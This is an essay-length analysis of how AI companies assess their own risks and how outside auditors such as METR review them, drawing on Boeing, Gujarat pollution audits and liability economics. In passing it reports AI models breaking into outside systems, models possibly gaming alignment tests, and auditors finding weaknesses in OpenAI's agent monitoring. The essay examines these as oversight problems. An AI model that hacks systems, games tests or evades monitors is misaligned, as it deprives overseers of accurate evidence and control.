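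Anthropic published both, but someone still had to turn them into a rating. Similarly, for misalignment, the company thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" because recent incidents had made it less certain. According to The Next Web, senior people at the company argued on both sides. When the same evidence can support either of two adjacent ratings, the rating depends partly on who makes the decision.

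In February, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to show that a model was below the company's threshold for automated research, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. It took the cautious step of writing a report on sabotage risk even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even an honest company with excellent staff would struggle to tell whether its AI systems might try to undermine human control, because nobody has a settled method for measuring this in powerful systems. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model better behaved or only better at the tests.

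### Who gains from a good result

When evidence is uncertain, a company's interests can influence its conclusions. A low risk rating lets a developer launch a product, keep its customers and reassure investors. Anthropic's interest in the outcome of its assessments became more direct in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public.

Self-assessment can favor a model when diligent staff check failures more carefully than passes. Suppose a test is so noisy that a borderline model passes half the time. Staff accept a pass, but after a failure they suspect a fault in the test and run it once more. The model will then pass three times in four, even though nobody has falsified anything and every rerun seemed justified.

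One of Anthropic's mistakes fits this pattern. After its models broke into outside systems, the company wrote to Congress blaming a misconfigured test rather than misaligned goals, then walked the letter back. By September, its own experiments had undermined that explanation. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei has agreed the company could have handled the letter better. The original explanation was natural, since somebody had left a connection open, but it was also the one that best suited a company facing new regulation.

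### What METR found when it checked

Outside reviewers have assessed several of these self-assessments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the first, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR agreed that the risk was low. METR (March 2026) later reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, found weak reasoning in places, and doubted whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough.

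The May 2026 review was much more critical. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included a survey of how employees used Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

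Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. Suppose a company asks 20 researchers whether a model could do their job, and 19 say no while one leaves the question blank. Reporting that all 20 said no changes the count by only one, but it could hide a researcher who was unsure. Even 20 actual noes would be limited evidence. If the 20 were a random sample from a large staff, the method used earlier for clean test runs gives a 95% upper bound of about 14% on the share who would have said yes.

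METR also found that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate the work, and that this could also lead to the feared outcome. After Anthropic revised the section, METR assessed the new text in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and still did not find the conclusion adequately supported.

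METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone. It was persuaded by evidence that had accumulated since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. Anthropic's decision to release the model turned out well, but the published argument did not justify it, and some of the evidence that persuaded METR could not have existed at the time.

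In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the section on misalignment in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report.

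In its November verdict on automated research, METR found that the risk was low but that the models might already be past the early-warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning is meant to come before the risk is high. Missing it may do no immediate harm, but it leaves a company less time to prepare for the next models. Readers can't retrace much of METR's reasoning in its wider study of research at Anthropic, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

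### Right conclusion, weak argument

The reliability of Anthropic's self-assessments depends on how often Anthropic would rate a dangerous model "low." METR's agreement with the ratings can't establish this if the risk from current models really is low, because even a careless assessor who wrote "low" every time would then have a perfect record.

Suppose that 90% of models are low-risk. A company's assessment correctly rates 99% of these as low, but its methods are so insensitive that it also gives a low rating to 80% of the high-risk ones. The chance that a model rated "low" really is low-risk is then:

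(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.92

A low rating raises the probability that a model is low-risk from 90% to only 92%. If the methods missed just 10% of high-risk models, the same rating would raise it to about 99%. The weaker assessment is still correct for 92% of the models it rates low, but almost entirely because most models were low-risk to begin with.

This is why Jurkovic and colleagues' doubts about detection matter more than their agreement with the rating. Their main reason for agreeing, that a model unable to do catastrophic harm is safe even if monitoring is poor, also gets weaker with each more capable model. The company will then have to rely on its safeguards and alignment tests, the part of its case that METR found least convincing.

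Outsiders can also recheck an adequate argument when circumstances change, which they can't do with a correct guess. If Anthropic had shown that its monitors catch 95% of planted sabotage attempts, an auditor could repeat the test with the next model.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how much can go wrong with self-assessment even when the company can't rewrite the criteria. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the public standard for aircraft safety but lets manufacturers' employees, called authorized representatives, do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing pays the salaries of the representatives who check its aircraft.

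The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a wrong reading from a single sensor activated MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

Later inquiries found all three of the remaining weaknesses. The scope was too narrow because Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA as a change to an existing system that would activate only in limited conditions. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had therefore not focused on it. Key FAA certification engineers didn't know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development.

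The House of Representatives transportation committee published its own findings in September 2020. It had obtained minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. They were concerned that calling it a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. They therefore chose to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing system, and an authorized representative agreed.

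The committee also found that Boeing had evidence against one of its main assumptions. Under safety guidelines, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to this kind of fault within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. Some authorized representatives knew about the test but did not tell the FAA.

Boeing had a strong financial interest in a favourable answer because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities also found signs of undue pressure and concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS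 to assess it independently.

An external standard stops a company from moving the threshold, but the threshold can still be in the wrong place. The FAA and Boeing both maintained that the MAX had complied with the public standard, and the House committee took the crashes of a compliant aircraft as evidence that the standard needed fixing.

Aviation has delegated checks for decades while flying became extremely safe, so one disaster doesn't show that delegation usually fails. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. When Congress reformed certification in December 2020, it kept delegation but gave the FAA a say in who the company's representatives are and introduced penalties for managers who unduly pressure them.

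### What insiders do better

Boeing's employees had the most important evidence, from a 2012 simulator session, six years before the first crash. An outsider inspecting the finished aircraft in 2017 might never have thought to ask about that session. The failure was in how the evidence was handled after an insider found it.

Employees of AI companies have the same advantage. They know which tests people distrust, which results surprised them and which settings someone changed in a hurry. Anthropic's staff could search the contractors' chats as soon as they learned about the gap, whereas an outside auditor would first have had to negotiate access to 133 million private conversations.

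Insiders can also act quickly once they know about a problem. In April 2026, an outsider warned Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. But Anthropic had not found the problem through self-assessment, and this access had been possible for several weeks.

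Companies sometimes take more expensive steps as well. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei listed strict biological filters and a delay to Mythos among the steps that had cost Anthropic money. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed part of their training to improve safety after the summer's incidents. People inside the companies had to take these steps, though an outside reviewer could have recommended them.

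Publishing failures is the strongest evidence in favour of self-assessment. Anthropic reported its late tests in 2024, corrected its February rating and disclosed a fourth cybersecurity incident that it had missed in its first search. Such admissions are more credible than reassurances because a company has little reason to invent something that hurts it.

In August, Anthropic went further and published criticism of its own report, written by a copy of Mythos 5. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything the company knew. In a review produced after 24 minutes, the model described the misalignment section as candid and largely faithful, but considered one part of the report "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had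 failed repeatedly, and objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said it would have been worth addressing the first two in more detail if it had had more time. The review was useful, but a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models, a conflict of interest that the model itself pointed out. Any blind spot in the model could affect both its conduct and its review.

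Disclosures can't show how many failures a company missed or kept to itself. A company that publishes ten mistakes might be careless or unusually open. It would be unfair to rank Anthropic below competitors that publish less, because most of the evidence against its self-assessments comes from documents it chose to release.

### What an independent internal audit can fix

Most of the self-assessments described here came from the people responsible for the work or from managers who had approved it. An internal audit department that reports to the board could reduce all four weaknesses, some much more than others.

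| Weakness | What internal auditors can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The company writes and revises the criteria | Record which version applied, assess the model under the old and new wordings, and tell the board about changes made during an assessment | The company still decides where to set the threshold |
| It chooses the scope | List every model and every route to it, then choose samples without management's approval | Risks that nobody at the company has thought of |
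| It interprets ambiguous evidence | Recalculate results from the raw data, and insist that staff decide in advance what would count as a bad result | Questions that current methods can't settle |
| It gains from a favourable result | Protect auditors' pay and careers from managers who want a launch | The auditors still depend on the company |

Scope would probably improve the most. Besides listing every route to the models, an auditor would have known to test the setting that switched off logging, because a department that relies on logs has to check that they are complete.

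Internal auditors could catch simple errors of interpretation as easily as external ones. Anyone who compared the published survey figures with the original answers would have seen the blank answer. Deciding in advance how many times to run a noisy test would stop staff from rerunning only the failures. But auditors cannot settle whether a model behaves well because of its values or because it recognises the test, no matter whom they report to. On such questions, they are most useful when they keep the company from claiming more certainty than it has.

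Auditors have less influence over the criteria. They can warn the board that a threshold is vague, or that management rewrote it a week before the cut-off date, but the board can approve the change anyway.

The company's interest in the result is the hardest weakness to reduce. A direct line to the board might have helped Boeing's representatives, who worried about what would happen if they reported pressure. But directors also want the company to succeed, and an auditor whose findings stop the most important launch of the year may put her own job and her colleagues' jobs at risk. Anthropic recognises the problem in its rules for choosing external reviewers, which exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company, as all employees have, or a close personal relationship with someone who works there.

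## Do outside auditors do better?

An outside auditor has no career to protect inside the company. But the company usually chooses her, pays her and decides whether to hire her again, which gives her a different reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have an outside firm measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Traditionally, each factory hired its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

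The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Random selection makes the two groups alike on average, so any later difference between them is probably an effect of the new system, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so auditors couldn't win customers by being lenient.
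2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so they didn't depend on the plant for their money.
3. Independent engineers soon repeated a random sample of the measurements, a step known as back-checking.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. Back-checks put the real share at 59%. For every 100 plants, then, auditors gave 93 favourable reports, of which at least 52 were false. A plant picked at random had a 41% chance of complying, and a favourable report raised that to at most 44% (41/93), so the regulator was learning almost nothing from these audits.

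Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked in both groups at the same time reported more honestly under the new system, so the improvement came from their incentives rather than their characters. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Gujarat began assigning auditors at random in 2015.

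The changes were made together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. It also compared two kinds of outside auditor, not outsiders with employees. And smoke is easier to audit than AI, since two engineers can measure the same chimney and compare the result with a numerical limit. Still, the finding is a reason to worry about the White House accord, under which each AI company hires its own auditor, as the plants did under the old system.

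### Few audits to read in New York

Employers also choose and pay the auditor under New York City's Local Law 144, but a more basic problem is that few employers appear to publish the audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports, from fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 of the required notices telling applicants about the hiring tool.

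The other 95% may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a human decision. The city's rules define that phrase narrowly. The tool's output must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or override a human's conclusion. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool and doesn't have to publish its reasons.

The bank in the earlier examples could say its recruiters treat the ranking as one factor among several. A student who found no audit on its website couldn't tell whether the bank was right, was mistaken, or had commissioned an audit and disliked the result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the absence of a posted audit doesn't show whether the employer has complied.

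Because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, the published audits probably also look better than the unpublished ones would. The law sets no minimum for women's selection rate relative to men's, but an audit showing that women were selected at 60% of the men's rate would give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim. The employers with the worst results therefore have the strongest reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them.

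In December 2025, the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received only two in two years. This method works poorly because a rejected applicant may never learn that software ranked her. People who wanted to complain might also have failed, because the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls.

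The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Their review was in effect a back-check on the enforcement agency. The gap is almost as striking as the one in Gujarat, though the 17 cases were only potential violations.

### What companies did with 179 serious findings

Even a published finding may change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Stephen Casper and three co-authors, November 2026) examines 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contain 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

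Casper and his co-authors selected 211 adverse findings that rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might represent a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

A company's action counts as a response only if the company publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly connected it to the finding. Suppose an institute reports a trick that gets past a model's weapons filter. It counts if the company announces that it has blocked the trick and credits the institute, but not if it blocks the trick the same day without telling anyone, or announces only that it has "improved safeguards".

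The 86% therefore measures how often the public can't see a response, rather than how often companies do nothing. A company may have good reason to keep quiet, since a detailed account of a repair can help attackers find the next weakness. It may also have found the fault before the institute did and see no reason to give credit. Announced mitigations don't always work either, so some of the 25 findings with a public response may not have been fixed.

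Governments did little more, at least publicly. The study documents some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. In Gujarat, accurate reports went to a regulator that could punish polluters, whereas an AI evaluator often has to rely on bad publicity and the company's goodwill. The study recommends formal mechanisms for response and follow-up, like those for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Even requiring companies to send a regulator a confidential written reply within 30 days would help, because the regulator could then tell whether they had quietly fixed a problem or ignored it.

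### What independence requires

In practice, an auditor's independence depends on her having a separate employer, but also on who appoints and pays her, what she can examine and publish, and whether anyone later checks that the company has fixed the faults.

The Gujarat experiment changed both how auditors were paid and how they were appointed. For AI, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and use standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also recommend a waiting period for people moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the company. For example, developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose an auditor at random from an approved list. Several of these researchers work for organisations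 that assess AI companies and could gain from more auditing, although the rules would restrict those organisations too.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. One of Anthropic's evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, partnered with the company in December 2025 to sell services based on Claude. Accenture is too large to depend on one partner, but it has an interest in Claude's reputation.

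METR's August 2026 funding update, by contrast, reports about $71 million in commitments over six months, so METR doesn't depend on income from each audit. But AI companies have given it access to models and free tokens, the units in which companies measure and sell model use. A group that studies frontier models can't easily do without such access, and a company could make it harder to get after a critical report.

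Outside auditors with enough access do find faults that insiders have missed. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Documents alone wouldn't have been enough. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving her none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily." An employee can point out the few documents that matter or mention a test that nobody wrote up.

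### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 study of AI research at Anthropic illustrates what deep access can add. In its public August report, Anthropic had acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The factor of 2 mattered because Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on the pace of progress doubling.

Readers of the public version of the report saw only "not yet", but the private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The private version's central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but that the company had plausibly exceeded two overall. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

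METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, and data on computing power and staffing. METR also interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it couldn't check Anthropic's scores by running its own tests.

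The main analysis used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as they had since March 2024. The confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

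Most of the METR team still concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, partly because of evidence that the public can't see. A factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. AP (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, leaving out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

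Employees' impressions would have been a poor substitute for the study. In informal polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. That figure and the study's could both be right, because a researcher who writes the code for an experiment in an afternoon still has to wait for the training run, and the result may be useless. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they just found what they were looking for.

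### Who decides what readers can see

The study's redactions are a serious weakness for anyone outside the two organisations. For example, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. According to METR, Anthropic aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

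Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of how it speeds up research would help its rivals do the same. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", according to Brinsa.

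The terms of METR's work at Anthropic have changed quickly.

| Work | Could Anthropic block publication? | What could Anthropic redact? | What could METR reveal about redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October review of the misalignment section | Yes | It had a right to redact but didn't use it | METR disclosed both the right and the lack of redactions |
| November study of AI research | METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether important findings depended on it |
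| New terms announced on 15 October | No | Information in narrow categories defined in advance | Also whether METR considers the redactions justified |

The November study came out three weeks after Anthropic announced the new terms, but it had begun in August and allowed much broader redactions, so the evidence missing from it doesn't show how well the new terms work. METR reported that the companies in its earlier four-company pilot had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Heavy redaction isn't inevitable, although a study of how quickly a company improves its models is bound to involve more trade secrets than a study of its monitoring.

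The new categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture, according to Dmytro Syzov (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. But Anthropic decides which items fall into them, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out. If METR wanted to publish a chart showing that a new training method makes a model harder to monitor, Anthropic could classify the method as architecture and remove the chart. METR could tell readers that it disagreed, but could not show them why.

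Some redaction is necessary, because no sensible auditor would publish customers' data or a working way to bypass a weapons filter. Chiodo therefore went too far when he told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety." Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, makes a better objection, which is that she expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company couldn't redact a finding just because it was unfavourable, but an unfavourable finding may also contain a trade secret. An arbitrator whom both sides accept could settle such cases better than either side.

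Cotra, who works at METR, gives another reason to publish as much evidence as possible. It lets outsiders evaluate the auditors. If an auditor publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a careful investigation from a careless one, and a company can hire whichever auditor is friendliest. She also thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to confirm or refute, so it is too early to talk of "verification", and that outside investigators should mostly produce new evidence. Her standard counts against the November study, even if METR had good reasons to accept the terms.

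Governments could review evidence that the public can't see. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give full reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and publish redacted versions. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should demand the unredacted evidence from Anthropic.

### Evaluators with desks in the office

Under the new arrangement, Anthropic has given six METR employees laptops, workspace and roughly the same access as its own risk teams. It encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. This gives the auditors the access to people that Chiodo demanded, but it also creates the danger he warned Krywko about, that auditors who have a badge, a desk and Friday drinks with the staff find it hard to criticise people they have befriended. Edwards called such an arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

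Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the largest banks. But in a 2009 report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Columbia professor David Beim found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. And bank examiners have legal authority, whereas METR's team is there because Anthropic invited it. Rotating evaluators every few months would make friendships less of a problem, but each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

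Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public funding and a legal right to stay would be the most valuable additions, because Anthropic could no longer end the arrangement after a critical report.

### Four levels of assurance

"Outside audit" can mean anything from a few days of testing to months inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's own claims and so needs more access.

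| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Access needed | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties, relying heavily on what the company says | Some non-public information about that system | Yes; the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | How the company as a whole handles its risks, with less reliance on its statements | Much more non-public information, such as governance records and staff interviews | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
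| AAL-3 | The same, with fewer assumptions left unchecked | Access across the company's systems and processes, deep enough to check its account independently | No |
| AAL-4 | That the company isn't deceiving the auditor about anything important | Evidence that the company couldn't selectively withhold or falsify | No |

Anthropic's unfiltered contractor chats illustrate how the levels differ. An AAL-1 auditor might send forbidden requests to the public product, see the classifiers block them, and report that the classifiers work. At AAL-2, she would ask for a list of every way people reach the models and interview the staff who run each one, and somebody might mention the contractors. At AAL-3, she would build the list herself from the company's technical records. At AAL-4, she would also have to rule out a secret route or an undeclared model, perhaps by accounting for all of the company's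 computing power.

For its November study, METR had some of the access that AAL-2 requires, including interviews and private data. But the study covered a single question, and METR relied on scores that Anthropic supplied. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally and say the most advanced developers should reach AAL-2 soon. This is realistic, but it means that no outside audit in the near future will be able to rule out deliberate deception by the company being audited.

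### Confidentiality, scarce experts and false reassurance

Giving outsiders access to a company's secrets increases the risk of theft. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. The drawback is that colleagues who don't know about a project can't point out its mistakes.

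Attackers have already targeted auditors. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 someone stole a key to public models and used a large amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An auditor that works for every leading developer would be an even more attractive target, since one break-in could expose secrets from all of them.

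Qualified auditors are also scarce. METR alone has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so its staff are experienced, but a blind spot in its methods could affect the oversight of most of the industry. Randomly assigning auditors, which worked in Gujarat, would help little if only two on the list were competent. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, says evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. She also warns that testing a model without its harness, the software that turns it into an agent, can be misleading, because a weaker model with a better harness may outperform a stronger one.

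Brundage and colleagues recommend a programme to accredit auditors, partnerships between specialist firms, and a body that audits the auditors. Accreditation would help buyers avoid incompetent firms, but it can't produce experts quickly, and a strict scheme would make them even scarcer at first.

The least visible harm is false reassurance. The old audits in Gujarat were probably worse than no audits. They gave the regulator official measurements that were mostly wrong, while having no measurements might have prompted it to send its own engineers. An AI company could do similar damage without lying. It could advertise that METR agreed its risk was "low" and leave out that METR attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities. It could also keep citing the report after releasing a much more capable model.

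Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors attach conditions to each conclusion and withdraw it automatically when the conditions no longer hold. For example, an auditor might write that her finding applies only until the company trains a more capable model, connects the current one to new tools or changes its monitoring, one of which could happen within days at a leading developer.

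## When do proactive audits work better than reactive ones, and how do they fit together?

If the conclusions of a pre-release audit can become outdated within days, it might be better for a company to audit less before launch and investigate more thoroughly when something goes wrong. Economists have long studied a similar choice in law. A government can set safety rules and check that people follow them, or it can let victims sue afterwards, so that the prospect of paying damages makes people careful.

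### Shavell's four conditions

The classic analysis is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), which a law journal published in 1984. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identifies four conditions that determine which approach works better:

1. Who knows more about the risk. If the people running a risky activity understand it better than the government does, lawsuits have the advantage, because they leave the choice of precautions to those people.
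2. Whether the injurer can pay. Someone who could cause more damage than they can pay for has too little reason to prevent it, which favours rules.
3. Whether the injurer can escape suit. Victims may not be able to trace the harm to its source, or the harm may be so widely spread that nobody sues. This also favours rules.
4. What administration costs. Inspectors have to check people who never harm anyone, while courts get involved only after harm, which favours lawsuits.

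Shavell concluded that liability suits most ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation.

A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), combines the second and third conditions. Let *h* be the harm, *y* the injurer's assets and *q* the chance that the victims sue. When deciding how much to spend on precautions, the injurer has reason to count the harm not as *h* but as:

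*q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the two. Suppose a model could cause $10 billion of damage, its developer could pay $1 billion, and there is an even chance that anyone traces the damage to the developer and sues. A developer that thought only about money would treat the damage as 0.5 × $1 billion, or $500 million, which is a twentieth of the true figure.

### From lawsuits to audits

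Shavell was writing about law, so applying his conditions to audits is an inference. The two cases are fairly similar, because a proactive audit checks conduct before any harm, as a safety inspection does, and a reactive audit checks it afterwards, as a court does. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, supports the comparison by pointing out that his cost argument is about timing and would also apply to a regulator who investigates after an accident. The main difference is that an audit doesn't make anyone pay, so a reactive audit deters carelessness only if a fine, a lawsuit or a loss of customers is likely to follow.

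A developer usually knows its own system better than an outside auditor does, which is a reason to let it choose many of its precautions and to judge the results later. In Shavell's model, a regulator who can't tell companies apart has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. But this advantage shrinks when the developer doesn't understand the risk either. An auditor who has worked at several developers may know of a danger that one of them hasn't yet met.

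A company's ability to pay matters because a reactive audit can explain a catastrophe but can't make a bankrupt company compensate the victims. The more the possible harm exceeds the company's assets, the stronger the case for auditing it beforehand.

Just as some harms never lead to a lawsuit, some never lead to a reactive audit, for example because rejected applicants don't know that software ranked them. In October 2026, a House Democrat proposed a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Easier lawsuits would help people who know that AI has harmed them, but people who don't know would still depend on proactive audits.

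Shavell's 2012 paper compares costs using the example of a restaurant that can install sprinklers for $2,000. A fire would cause $100,000 of harm, and sprinklers cut the risk of one from 4% to 1%. Inspecting every restaurant for sprinklers costs $500 each. If a court checks only after a fire, owners still install sprinklers, because going without would cost them an average of $4,000 in damages (4% × $100,000). Only 1% of restaurants then have a fire, so checking costs an average of $5 per restaurant. Random inspections cost almost as little. With a $100,000 fine for not having sprinklers, inspecting 2% of restaurants is just enough to make them worth buying, at an average cost of $10 per restaurant.

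But the threat of a lawsuit fails if the owner can't pay. An owner with only $10,000 stands to lose an average of $400 by going without sprinklers, so she has no financial reason to spend $2,000 on them.

Investigations after harm are rarer than audits before it, so each one can be more detailed. Shavell observes that New York's fire code appears to cover open flames near decorations but not hot halogen lamps near paper decorations. A court would certainly ask about the lamps if they had started a fire. Nobody auditing the bank's hiring software before launch would study every button, but an auditor tracing a complaint would find the one that rejects a whole page of applicants.

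| | Proactive audit | Reactive audit |
|---|---|---|
| What it can detect | Faults that somebody thought to look for, including ones that haven't hurt anyone | Faults that nobody predicted, if someone notices the harm or a near miss |
| When | Before launch or on a schedule, while the company can still cancel or restrict the product | After the failure, too late for the first victims |
| At whose expense | The company pays to check every product, including harmless ones | Victims bear the harm first; the company or the public then pays for the investigation |
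| With what evidence | Plans, tests and past records, which may not resemble future use | Logs and witnesses of a real event, if the company kept the logs |
| How the company can steer it | Choose the auditor, tests and timing, or train the model to pass a known test | Limit the period and records that the auditor sees, or promote a convenient explanation |

### A common fault and a rare one

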